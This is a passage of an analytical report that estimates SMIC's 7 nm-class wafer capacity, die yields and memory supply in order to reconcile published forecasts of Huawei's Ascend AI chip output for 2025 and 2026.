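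Stacking could raise compute per wafer a little in other ways. Signals travel shorter distances between layers than across a die, which lets the chip run faster and frees some of the area used to boost signals along long wires. Huawei reports a 13% higher peak clock speed on the folded phone chip. The same increase on an Ascend would add 13% to compute per wafer. An Ascend might gain less, though, because stacked layers are harder to cool and it draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 W for a phone chip.

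Yield could easily cancel that benefit. If the plant bonds whole wafers, it can't sort the dies first, so some good dies are bonded to bad ones. At a 49% yield, two wafers of 143 dies would make about 34 working stacks, compared with 70 if the plant joined only good dies. Bonding whole wafers would therefore halve the computing power per wafer, even before any bonding failures.

The same accounting applies to Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, which will reportedly stack logic made on a 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman will have nearly four times the transistor density of the Ascend 970, measured by the area of the stack. The advantage would be about twofold per square millimetre of wafer.

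### Peak and delivered performance

These comparisons are fair only if Huawei's and Nvidia's chips fall short of their peak speeds by the same proportion.

The most cited evidence that Huawei's chips achieve a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's is a finding by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reported by McGuire, that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's peak speed is 79% of the H100's, so by this measure the share it achieves is about three quarters of the H100's share. A 910C wafer at 30% yield would then provide as much compute as about 7 H100s instead of 9.5, and an H100 wafer would provide 6.1 times as much compute as a 910C wafer instead of 4.7 times.

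However, the comparison with Nvidia's chips depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek's figure was for inference (running trained models), but McGuire uses it to compare chips for training. Generating a model's answers often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on arithmetic, and the 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as an H100. If bandwidth were the only limit, the 35 packages from a 950 wafer could do nearly as much as the 44 from an H100 wafer. Huawei would need enough fast memory for all 35, and its supply is short. The 950PR has less than half the 950DT's bandwidth, so Huawei aims it at processing prompts, which takes more arithmetic.

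Training demands more of the software because thousands of chips have to exchange data and run together for weeks. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Software can greatly affect performance even on Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same rack produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip, depending on the program that ran the model. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than the range of plausible yields for the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could become competitive as Chinese AI companies use Ascend chips more and report problems. Chips that SMIC has already made, and those from later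 wafers, would then deliver more computing power without any improvement in SMIC's process.

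## Models of SMIC's wafer capacity and potential output

SMIC doesn't publish how many wafers it starts on its 7 nm-class processes. Outside estimates for 2025 and early 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 a month, and only part of that capacity goes to AI chips.

### Tools, buildings and company filings

Each wafer passes through many kinds of machine, so a fab's output is limited by whichever kind can process the fewest wafers. Analysts estimate how many wafers each kind could process and how many the building's floor space could support, then take the lowest figure.

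CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across two fabs, SN1 (focused on 14 nm chips) and SN2 (focused on 7 nm and 5 nm). But SMIC was making only about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month, because it lacked American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. According to the same sources, it then obtained such machines from two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei fab in Dongguan, completing the purchase in early 2025.

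Building space was the remaining limit. SMIC had said earlier that SN1 and SN2 had room for a combined 85,000 wafers a month, split evenly, or about 42,500 at SN2. But CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. CSIS couldn't tell whether SMIC would also use SN1 or had found a way to raise SN2's output.

SMIC would not need an extreme number of scanners. At the earlier estimate of 66 wafers a day per scanner, it would need about 25 running nonstop to produce 50,000 wafers a month, and about 43 to produce 85,000.

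Equipment spending gives a rougher estimate of capacity at fabs that outsiders know less about. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of those machines went to engineers who took them apart to copy them, so spending overstates capacity. Other machines can sit idle after they are bought. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that SMIC's co-CEO, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that some equipment the company had bought might not form production lines that year because the matching equipment hadn't arrived.

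SMIC's filings give capacity only for the company as a whole. The trade site AnySilicon reports about 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC makes advanced chips on 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so this equals about 490,000 wafers of that size. Even a 7 nm-class capacity of 50,000 wafers a month would be only about a tenth of that. SMIC added monthly capacity for about 8,000 wafers of 300 mm that quarter, but all of it could be for older processes.

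Management's comments on demand don't settle the matter either. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao credited faster growth in AI-related orders for record third-quarter revenue. Zhao's examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which is an AI accelerator.

### The published estimates

Two estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 close to the target CSIS's sources described. Patel and colleagues projected 45,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. The investment bank Jefferies expected nearly 50,000 in 2025, with new capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, according to The National (2025).

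The Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much lower figure in February 2026. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) summarizes Nikkei's report that China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, wanted to reach 100,000 in one to two years, and hoped to add another 500,000 by 2030. All About Industries' *Chinese chip companies plan deep expansion of modern manufacturing technologies* states that the current figure and the 100,000 target are monthly, and that SMIC accounts for most of the current production.

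Morgan Stanley's figures cover only wafers for AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascends. Zafar took the figures from the same social media snippet as the bank's yield estimates.

| Origin | Reported by | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's sources | CSIS | SMIC, 7 nm | about 20,000 around the end of 2024; target of 50,000 for the end of 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis | Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
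| Jefferies | The National | SMIC, advanced processes | nearly 50,000 in 2025 |
| Nikkei | Reuters | China, 7 nm and 5 nm-class | under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS | Tom's Hardware | China, "advanced" fabs | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 in 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | Zafar | SMIC, AI chips only | 7,000 in 2025; at most 18,000 by 2027 |
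| SemiAnalysis | Patel and colleagues | SMIC, Ascend dies only | at most 20,000 |

The estimates for AI chips are closer together than those for total capacity. Morgan Stanley's 18,000 for 2027 and SemiAnalysis's ceiling of 20,000 are nearly the same, although SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC's total could be several times larger. But total capacity limits how many wafers SMIC could move from other products to AI chips.

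UBS's figures are the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware takes them to include 22 nm and 28 nm processes, in which case SMIC's 7 nm capacity would be well below 30,000 to 50,000. The bank's note also refers to "combined capacity expansion", so the figures could be annual additions rather than total capacity. Additions of that size in 2025 and 2026 would bring capacity more than halfway to the 2027 target, whereas if the figures are totals, capacity would have to almost triple in 2027 to reach it.

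### Fewer than 20,000 or more than 45,000

Nikkei may have counted wafers in production, while SemiAnalysis and Jefferies estimated how many wafers SMIC's equipment could process. Zhao's remark about idle machines supports this explanation. Nikkei's figure also matches the 20,000 that CSIS reported a year earlier, which supports the explanation if SMIC had installed the machines it bought from other Chinese companies but was still bringing them into use.

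The Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. That plan fits the lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month better than 45,000. Doubling 45,000 would give 90,000, which is 50% more than SemiAnalysis forecast for that year. The increase would also exceed the 300 mm capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month that Zhao expected SMIC to add across all processes in 2026. Doubling 20,000 would give 40,000 and account for about half of that expected addition.

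None of this rules out the higher estimates, because the Financial Times reported only a plan. But treating 45,000 or 50,000 as the number of wafers SMIC was processing at the end of 2025 probably assumes too much.

The 2030 target looks more like an ambition than a forecast. An extra 500,000 wafers a month would exceed SMIC's present capacity on all processes combined. SMM's *SEMI*, a news item on forecasts by the chip industry association SEMI, puts world capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2028. In December 2025, TrendForce saw little room for SMIC to expand, because export controls restrict spare parts as well as machines and the switch to Chinese equipment was making production less stable.

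### Hua Hong and the fabs linked to Huawei

SMIC will probably not remain China's only 7 nm producer. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Hua Hong's foundry business, Huali, is preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali was aiming for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Three of Reuters's sources said Huawei was working with Huali, and one said the AI chip designer Biren was already using the line for prototypes. With dies like the 910C's and a 20% yield, 3,000 wafers a month would supply nearly 290,000 packages a year before packaging losses, though a new line would probably do worse at first.

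The plants linked to Huawei are harder to assess. According to The Standard's account of the Financial Times report, one plant for Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of 2025, and two more in 2026. Together they could exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines at the time. Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans for its own plants, but Patel and colleagues believe it owns and operates them.

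As of February 2026, the public evidence still mostly showed preparation. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei, which described the Huawei-linked company PengXinWei as a base for research and pilot production and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as targeting chips more advanced than 10 nm. The article gives no wafer count for either company.

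Analysts who add these fabs to SMIC's total could count some machines twice. CSIS's sources said that equipment from Huawei's Dongguan fab had already moved to SMIC, so the original purchase no longer represents capacity there.

### Phone chips and rival AI designers

Huawei's phone chips and AI chips compete for wafers on both of SMIC's main 7 nm-class processes. The 910C and several Kirin phone chips use N+2. A teardown described in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) places Huawei's flagship phone processor on N+3, the process Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to use. According to CSIS, Huawei also needs 7 nm wafers for laptops, data-centre processors and telecommunications equipment.

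CSIS puts SMIC's yield on phone chips at 50% to 70%. About 449 dies the size of the Kirin 9030 fit on a wafer, so 225 to 314 of them would be usable. Chips for every ten million phones a year would take about 2,700 to 3,700 wafers a month. Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, according to Epoch AI. If 30 million phones a year used these chips, they would need 8,000 to 11,000 wafers a month, more than Morgan Stanley assigned to AI chips in 2025. Phones and AI chips together would need 15,000 to 18,000 wafers a month, which would fit even within Nikkei's figure.

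Huawei could free many of those wafers by making fewer phones. Patel and colleagues point out that China's other phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still get processors from TSMC, so the country's phone supply doesn't depend on SMIC. They also believe Huawei gets networking chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. A shortage or a government order could therefore shift wafers to AI chips faster than SMIC could build new lines.

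Huawei shares SMIC's N+2 capacity with Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, according to TrendForce. Cambricon alone reportedly wanted to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026. At the 20% yield reported for Cambricon, that would take about 2,600 wafers a month if each accelerator used one die as large as the 910B's, and twice as many if each used two.

Huawei is likely to get priority for SMIC's wafers. CSIS's sources said that Huawei's size and influence with the Chinese government give it more leverage over SMIC than any other customer has, enough to restrict its rivals' share. This affects China's total output of AI chips less than it affects whose chips SMIC makes, because SMIC can still use a wafer refused to Cambricon to make Huawei's Ascend chips.

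### From wafers to potential chips

Analysts estimate output by multiplying total wafer capacity by the share assigned to AI chips, the gross dies per wafer and the yield. The table applies this method to the Ascend 910C, assuming 80 dies per wafer, two dies per package and no packaging losses.

| AI wafers per month | Basis | 910Cs per year at 20% die yield | 910Cs per year at 40% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
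| 7,000 | Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 0.7 million | 1.3 million |
| 18,000 | Morgan Stanley, 2027 maximum | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |
| 20,000 | SemiAnalysis's ceiling for Ascends | 1.9 million | 3.8 million |
| 50,000 | CSIS's sources, all 7 nm capacity | 4.8 million | 9.6 million |
| 100,000 | Nikkei, target for all advanced capacity | 9.6 million | 19.2 million |

In CSIS's example, SMIC makes 400,000 910Cs a month from 50,000 wafers at a 20% yield, which matches the table's 4.8 million a year. A 75% packaging yield would reduce that to 3.6 million. CSIS thought it unlikely that SMIC would use all its capacity for 910Cs.

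Patel and colleagues' claim in SemiAnalysis that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month" can't be right as written. At Morgan Stanley's 78 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.56 million dies before any are rejected. At yields of 20% to 40%, about 310,000 to 620,000 would work each month, or 3.7 to 7.5 million a year. They almost certainly meant millions a year, and Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* restates the claim as several million chips annually.

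Their other figures mostly hold up. They say SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. At a 20% yield, a million good dies a year takes about 5,200 wafers a month, or 9% of the 60,000 they forecast for 2026. But they say that, with unlimited memory, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At a 20% yield, that would take 52,000 wafers a month, nearly all of SMIC's capacity. Making that many from 20,000 wafers a month would take a yield of at least 52%, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their yields are conservative.

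Improving yield can raise output about as much as adding equipment. Morgan Stanley expected the number of AI wafers to rise 2.6-fold between 2025 and 2027, and yield to rise 2.3-fold, from 30% to 70%. Together, these changes would increase the number of good dies sixfold.

### Potential output and actual output

All these totals describe what SMIC could make if the wafer, allocation and yield assumptions were correct, rather than what it has made. As IFP pointed out in October 2025, projections of China's AI chip production rested mostly on models of this kind, without direct evidence that SMIC was making Huawei's AI chips in volume.

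A large wafer capacity is therefore compatible with a small chip output. The National contrasts Jefferies's 50,000 wafers a month with an assessment by Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025. If all 200,000 were 910Cs, making them would take only about 2,100 wafers a month at a 20% yield, or 2,800 with packaging losses. Kessler's figure may have been too low, as Patel and colleagues argue, but Jefferies's estimate doesn't contradict it.

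Huawei's plans also required much less than SMIC's full capacity. Its goal for 2026 was up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News. Making that many dies would take about 8,300 wafers a month at a 20% yield if they were the size of the 910B's, or about 2,500 at a 38% yield if they were the size of the Ascend 950's, which are smaller. The real requirement would be lower because the goal included dies already in stock. Epoch AI thinks memory currently limits Huawei more than wafers do, though this could change if Huawei put more logic in each chip for the same amount of memory.

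Output also lags capacity. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Most chips finished in 2026 would then come from wafers started in 2025. If capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month during 2025, and to 60,000 during 2026, the chips finished in 2026 would come from an average of about 40,000 wafers a month, a third less than capacity at the end of 2026.

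According to Channel Insider, SMIC's management has said that utilization generally peaks at around 95% because research, engineering and product testing use the rest of the capacity. That figure covers the whole company, and these uses probably take up a larger share of capacity on processes that SMIC is still improving.

### IFP's comparison of national capacity

IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for logic at 7 nm and below in 2025, after adjusting for transistor density. It used data from SEMI for world capacity and from SemiAnalysis and an unnamed market research firm for Chinese capacity.

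The following calculation roughly reproduces the ratio. SEMI's figure of 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, growing by 14%, gives about 970,000 in 2025. If 45,000 of those were Chinese, the rest of the world had 20.5 times as many. IFP's density figures make each non-Chinese wafer equivalent to about 1.8 Chinese ones, which raises the ratio to 37. Using Nikkei's figure of 20,000 Chinese wafers instead of 45,000 would raise it to about 86.

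With IFP's yields of 12.5% for China and 60% elsewhere, the ratio rises to between 170 and 180. This result depends heavily on the Chinese yield, as the table shows.

| Chinese yield | Origin of the yield | Capacity ratio after yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Bottom of IFP's range | 420–456 |
| 12.5% | IFP's midpoint | 168–182 |
| 20% | CSIS; top of IFP's range | 105–114 |
| 30% | Morgan Stanley | 70–76 |
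| 40% | Financial Times | 53–57 |

Using the top of IFP's range would cut its ratio by more than a third. CSIS's sources rejected the Financial Times's 40% and insisted the figure was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked at reduced performance.

The two yields may also be defined differently. CSIS's 20% includes only fully functional dies, whereas IFP describes Nvidia's 60% to 80% as normal commercial yields, which probably include dies with some parts switched off. CSIS says about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Comparing that with SMIC's 20% would give a ratio of about 73 to 79.

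IFP's adjustment also applies the yields of large AI dies to every advanced wafer, although many carry phone chips. At the defect densities that IFP's yields imply, about 65% of SMIC's phone dies would work, compared with 92% of those made elsewhere. If all the wafers carried phone chips, the capacity ratio would be only about 50 to 54.

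## Counts and teardowns of finished chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Making them would take about 7,000 SMIC wafers a month at middling yields, well below most estimates of SMIC's capacity. Chips from 2024 and 2025 are a poor test of those estimates because TSMC may have made every logic die in them.

### TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C

TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910C samples in 2025 and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025) adds that the two companies' memory was in different samples, so Huawei was probably using whichever stacks it could get.

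TSMC did not dispute the finding. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC said the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since halted production. TechInsights examined the 910B that year, and the 910C uses the same die.

US export rules bar TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Epoch AI says Huawei got around the rules in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through an intermediary it identifies as the Chinese company Sophgo. SemiAnalysis says Huawei received 2.9 million dies. At 80 dies per wafer, that would take at least 36,000 wafers, a year's output for a line running 3,000 wafers a month.

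A few samples can't show that all 910Cs used TSMC dies. Even if half of all 910Cs had used SMIC dies, two packages picked at random would both have had TSMC dies a quarter of the time. The number of dies TSMC shipped is more informative.

### Why shipments through 2025 don't reveal SMIC's yield

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each. If all the other chips had one die, the two years' shipments contained just under 2 million dies. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. The TSMC stock would have covered all of them, with more than 400,000 dies to spare. It would have been enough even if almost half of the 2024 chips were 910Cs.

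Huawei could therefore have shipped the same number of chips whether SMIC's yield was 40% or zero. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies, while Patel and colleagues say their totals include dies from both foundries. CSIS put the TSMC stock at more than 2 million dies. If the stock was only slightly above 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply nearly half a million dies over the two years. At a 30% yield, that would have taken about 800 wafers a month.

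SMIC may also have made dies that Huawei did not ship. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Huawei would then have entered 2026 with nearly 3 million spare dies from the two foundries. But this forecast fits poorly with their statement that unlimited memory would have raised Huawei's 2025 output only to 1.175 million chips. Shipment counts can't show whether SMIC made the extra dies, because they exclude dies in storage.

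### No published teardown of an SMIC-made Ascend

Nobody seems to have published a teardown in 2026 that shows an SMIC-made die in an Ascend. The SMIC chip that Ahmad and Wagner took apart that year was a Kirin phone processor.

The most detailed outside examination of an Ascend 950 is a set of software tests. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran a 950PR with 28 active AI cores and timed each core's reads from addresses across the chip's memory. The timings fell into two groups, which matched the chip's two compute dies. Such tests can show how a chip is organised but not who made it. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei hadn't named the foundry when it announced the 950.

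There is good indirect evidence, though, that SMIC makes the 950's dies. The 950 has FP8 and FP4 modes that the 910C lacks, so Huawei can't have built it from the old TSMC dies. TSMC says it stopped making those dies in 2024, and SMIC is the only Chinese foundry known to make 7 nm-class chips in volume. The main doubt is whether Huawei has found another intermediary for the 950, as Patel and colleagues believe it has for its networking chips and server processors. If SMIC does make the 950, shipments of that chip are the first good test of how many AI dies SMIC can make.

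### Shipment estimates

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output differ fourfold. The lowest is the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips, which Jeffrey Kessler presented at a congressional hearing in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

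| Origin | Reported by | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Bloomberg Law | at most 200,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 910Cs | about 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies |
| CFR, median case | McGuire | 400,000 | 1 million |
| CFR, high case | McGuire | 800,000 | 2 million |
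| SemiAnalysis | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler and SemiAnalysis may have been counting different things. *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) presents Kessler's figure as a limit on production capacity. If that figure covered only chips with SMIC dies, Huawei could still have shipped 805,000 chips by using TSMC dies. Kessler gave no public breakdown, and was answering lawmakers who worried that the export controls weren't working.

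Some of the disagreement comes from a misreading. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, and describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate. But the SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues, published three months earlier, gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire's "very aggressive" case for 2025 is therefore almost the same as SemiAnalysis's main estimate.

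The close match between SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI bases its memory model partly on SemiAnalysis's data and starts from the same stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks. ChinaTalk's similar cumulative total of about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs comes from Epoch AI.

For 2026, it is easy to confuse dies with packages. The 600,000 910Cs in Huawei's reported plan would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies. The other 400,000 dies would make 200,000 two-die chips, for a total of about 800,000 packages, or roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI notes that its 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expected shipments. That number is suspiciously close to the earlier 1.6 million dies, so someone may have reported dies as chips. But Huawei could also have raised its plans, and Epoch AI reached its total separately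 by adding up the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Packages in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

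Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, with a total computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% of the computing power.

Huawei's output was low despite strong demand. The 910C had sold out in China by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply couldn't keep up.

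### From finished chips back to wafers

The number of wafers SMIC would need is the number of finished chips divided by the number each wafer can supply. At a 49% yield, a wafer of 950s supplies about 35 packages, so the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's mix would take about 30,500 wafers. At a 30% yield, a wafer of 910Cs supplies 12 packages, so 430,000 of them would take about 35,800 wafers. The total is about 66,000 wafers a year, or 5,500 a month. With a packaging yield of 80%, the monthly figure rises to 6,900.

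| 950 die yield | 910C die yield | Wafers per month, no packaging losses | Wafers per month, 80% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 40% | 4,400 | 5,500 |
| 49% | 30% | 5,500 | 6,900 |
| 38% | 20% | 7,800 | 9,700 |
| 20% | 20% | 10,700 | 13,400 |

The calculation assumes that Huawei had no TSMC dies left, which probably makes the result too high. Patel and colleagues expected them to last until about June 2026. If SMIC made none of the earlier dies, about 400,000 TSMC dies would remain, enough for about 180,000 of the year's 910Cs. If SMIC made many of the earlier dies, more TSMC dies would remain. If there were enough for all 430,000 910Cs, SMIC would need to start only about 3,200 wafers a month, all for the 950.

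### Explaining the unused capacity

Whether any capacity is unaccounted for depends on which estimate is right. If Nikkei's figure of fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month is correct, little is. Huawei's phones could need 8,000 to 11,000 wafers a month, Cambricon about 2,600 and Ascends 6,900, for a total of 17,500 to 20,500.

SemiAnalysis's estimate implies an average of about 40,000 wafers a month for chips finished in 2026, but phone chips, Cambricon's chips and the Ascends would use only about half of that.

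Low yields could explain the gap only if they were well below most reported figures. For SMIC to use all the remaining wafers for Ascends and make no more than Epoch AI's total, yields would have to be about 13% for the 950 and 8% for the 910C. If Nikkei's capacity figure is right, the chip count is evidence against very low yields, because at 20% for both chips, Ascends and phones together would need more than 21,000 wafers a month.

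An overstated capacity estimate is the more plausible explanation for the gap, since SMIC's management has said that some of its new machines were waiting for matching equipment. SMIC's other customers may also take more wafers than these figures allow, but telecommunications chips and laptop processors would have to use as many wafers as all of Huawei's phones and Ascends combined to fill the gap. There is little public information on how many of these chips SMIC makes at 7 nm.

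A shortage of HBM could also leave capacity unused, because Huawei has little reason to order dies it can't package. Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not on lithography tools or TSMC's services. This suggests that Beijing considered HBM the more urgent problem, though it may have asked only for what it thought it could get.

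The 950PR is the main evidence that memory isn't the complete explanation. If its slower memory is as plentiful as Epoch AI believes, an HBM shortage can't be limiting it to 750,000 units. Those units need only about 2,200 wafers a month. Yet Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both into grades and sells weak dies with weak memory. It would have less reason to do this if it had a large surplus of good dies. SMIC's N+3 output may therefore be tight even if its total 7 nm-class capacity isn't. Packaging could also be holding the 950PR back, or Huawei may expect fewer customers for it than for the 950DT.

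Limited memory supply and overstated capacity together explain the low chip count better than yield does. Memory supply probably limits production of the 910C and 950DT. For the 950PR, the supply of good dies could matter just as much.

### The memory limit

A plant can finish a package only when it has both the logic dies and the memory:

*finished packages = packaging yield × the smaller of (sets of good dies) and (sets of memory)*

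Each Huawei 910C uses two logic dies and 128 GB of HBM in eight 16 GB stacks. China bought about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues say that 11.4 million came directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the December 2024 announcement of US controls on HBM and the compliance deadline.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million memory stacks. At an 80% packaging yield, making about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of them. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory was used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

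Smuggling is the least certain source. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei got some HBM by removing it from products that suppliers had packaged loosely for that purpose. Epoch AI estimates the volume by taking unusual revenue at two distributors accused of taking part and converting it to memory at $15 per GB. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

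That leaves HBM made in China, mainly by CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and the smaller XMC can supply enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs, assuming that Huawei uses the 96 GB version, which has four 24 GB stacks. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month to 30,000 during 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that rate only at the end of the year, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes another five months. These two assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

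When memory supply limits production, a better die yield doesn't produce more accelerators. To finish 320,000 950DTs at an 80% packaging yield, Huawei needs 400,000 sets of memory and as many pairs of good dies. At a 49% die yield, the dies take about 11,400 wafers. If the yield rose to 81%, compute per wafer, calculated from good dies, would rise by two thirds. The same wafers would supply 660,000 pairs, but Huawei would still finish only 320,000 chips. It could store the extra 260,000 pairs, or SMIC could start 6,900 wafers instead of 11,400 and use the rest of its capacity for something else.

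Huawei could use the extra dies in the 950PR, which has the same compute dies as the 950DT but different memory. The 950PR's 128 GB of memory runs at 1.6 TB/s, half the speed of the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large volumes. The purported package image shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. However, Huawei and TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* call it in-house HBM, and Shan and Patel also describe it as HBM. If they are right, the 950PR may compete with the 950DT for scarce stacking capacity, which would make the extra dies harder to use.

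### When wafers become the limit again

One forecast of the memory limit already looks too strict because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory than HBM. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei wouldn't be able to make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Chips with slower memory now make up half of Epoch AI's total for 2026. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 includes no more of them, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei could change course if the HBM shortage is bad enough.

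Chinese HBM production could also grow faster than expected. CXMT was already processing more than 250,000 memory wafers a month in 2025, and Patel and colleagues think that converting less than half of China's capacity would provide tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. CXMT still lacked much of the equipment for the conversion, though it could buy some of the most important tools from Japan. Ten million stacks would be enough for 2 million of the 96 GB version of the 950DT. At a 49% die yield, SMIC would need about 6,000 wafers a month to make enough dies for those chips, and twice as many for 20 million stacks.

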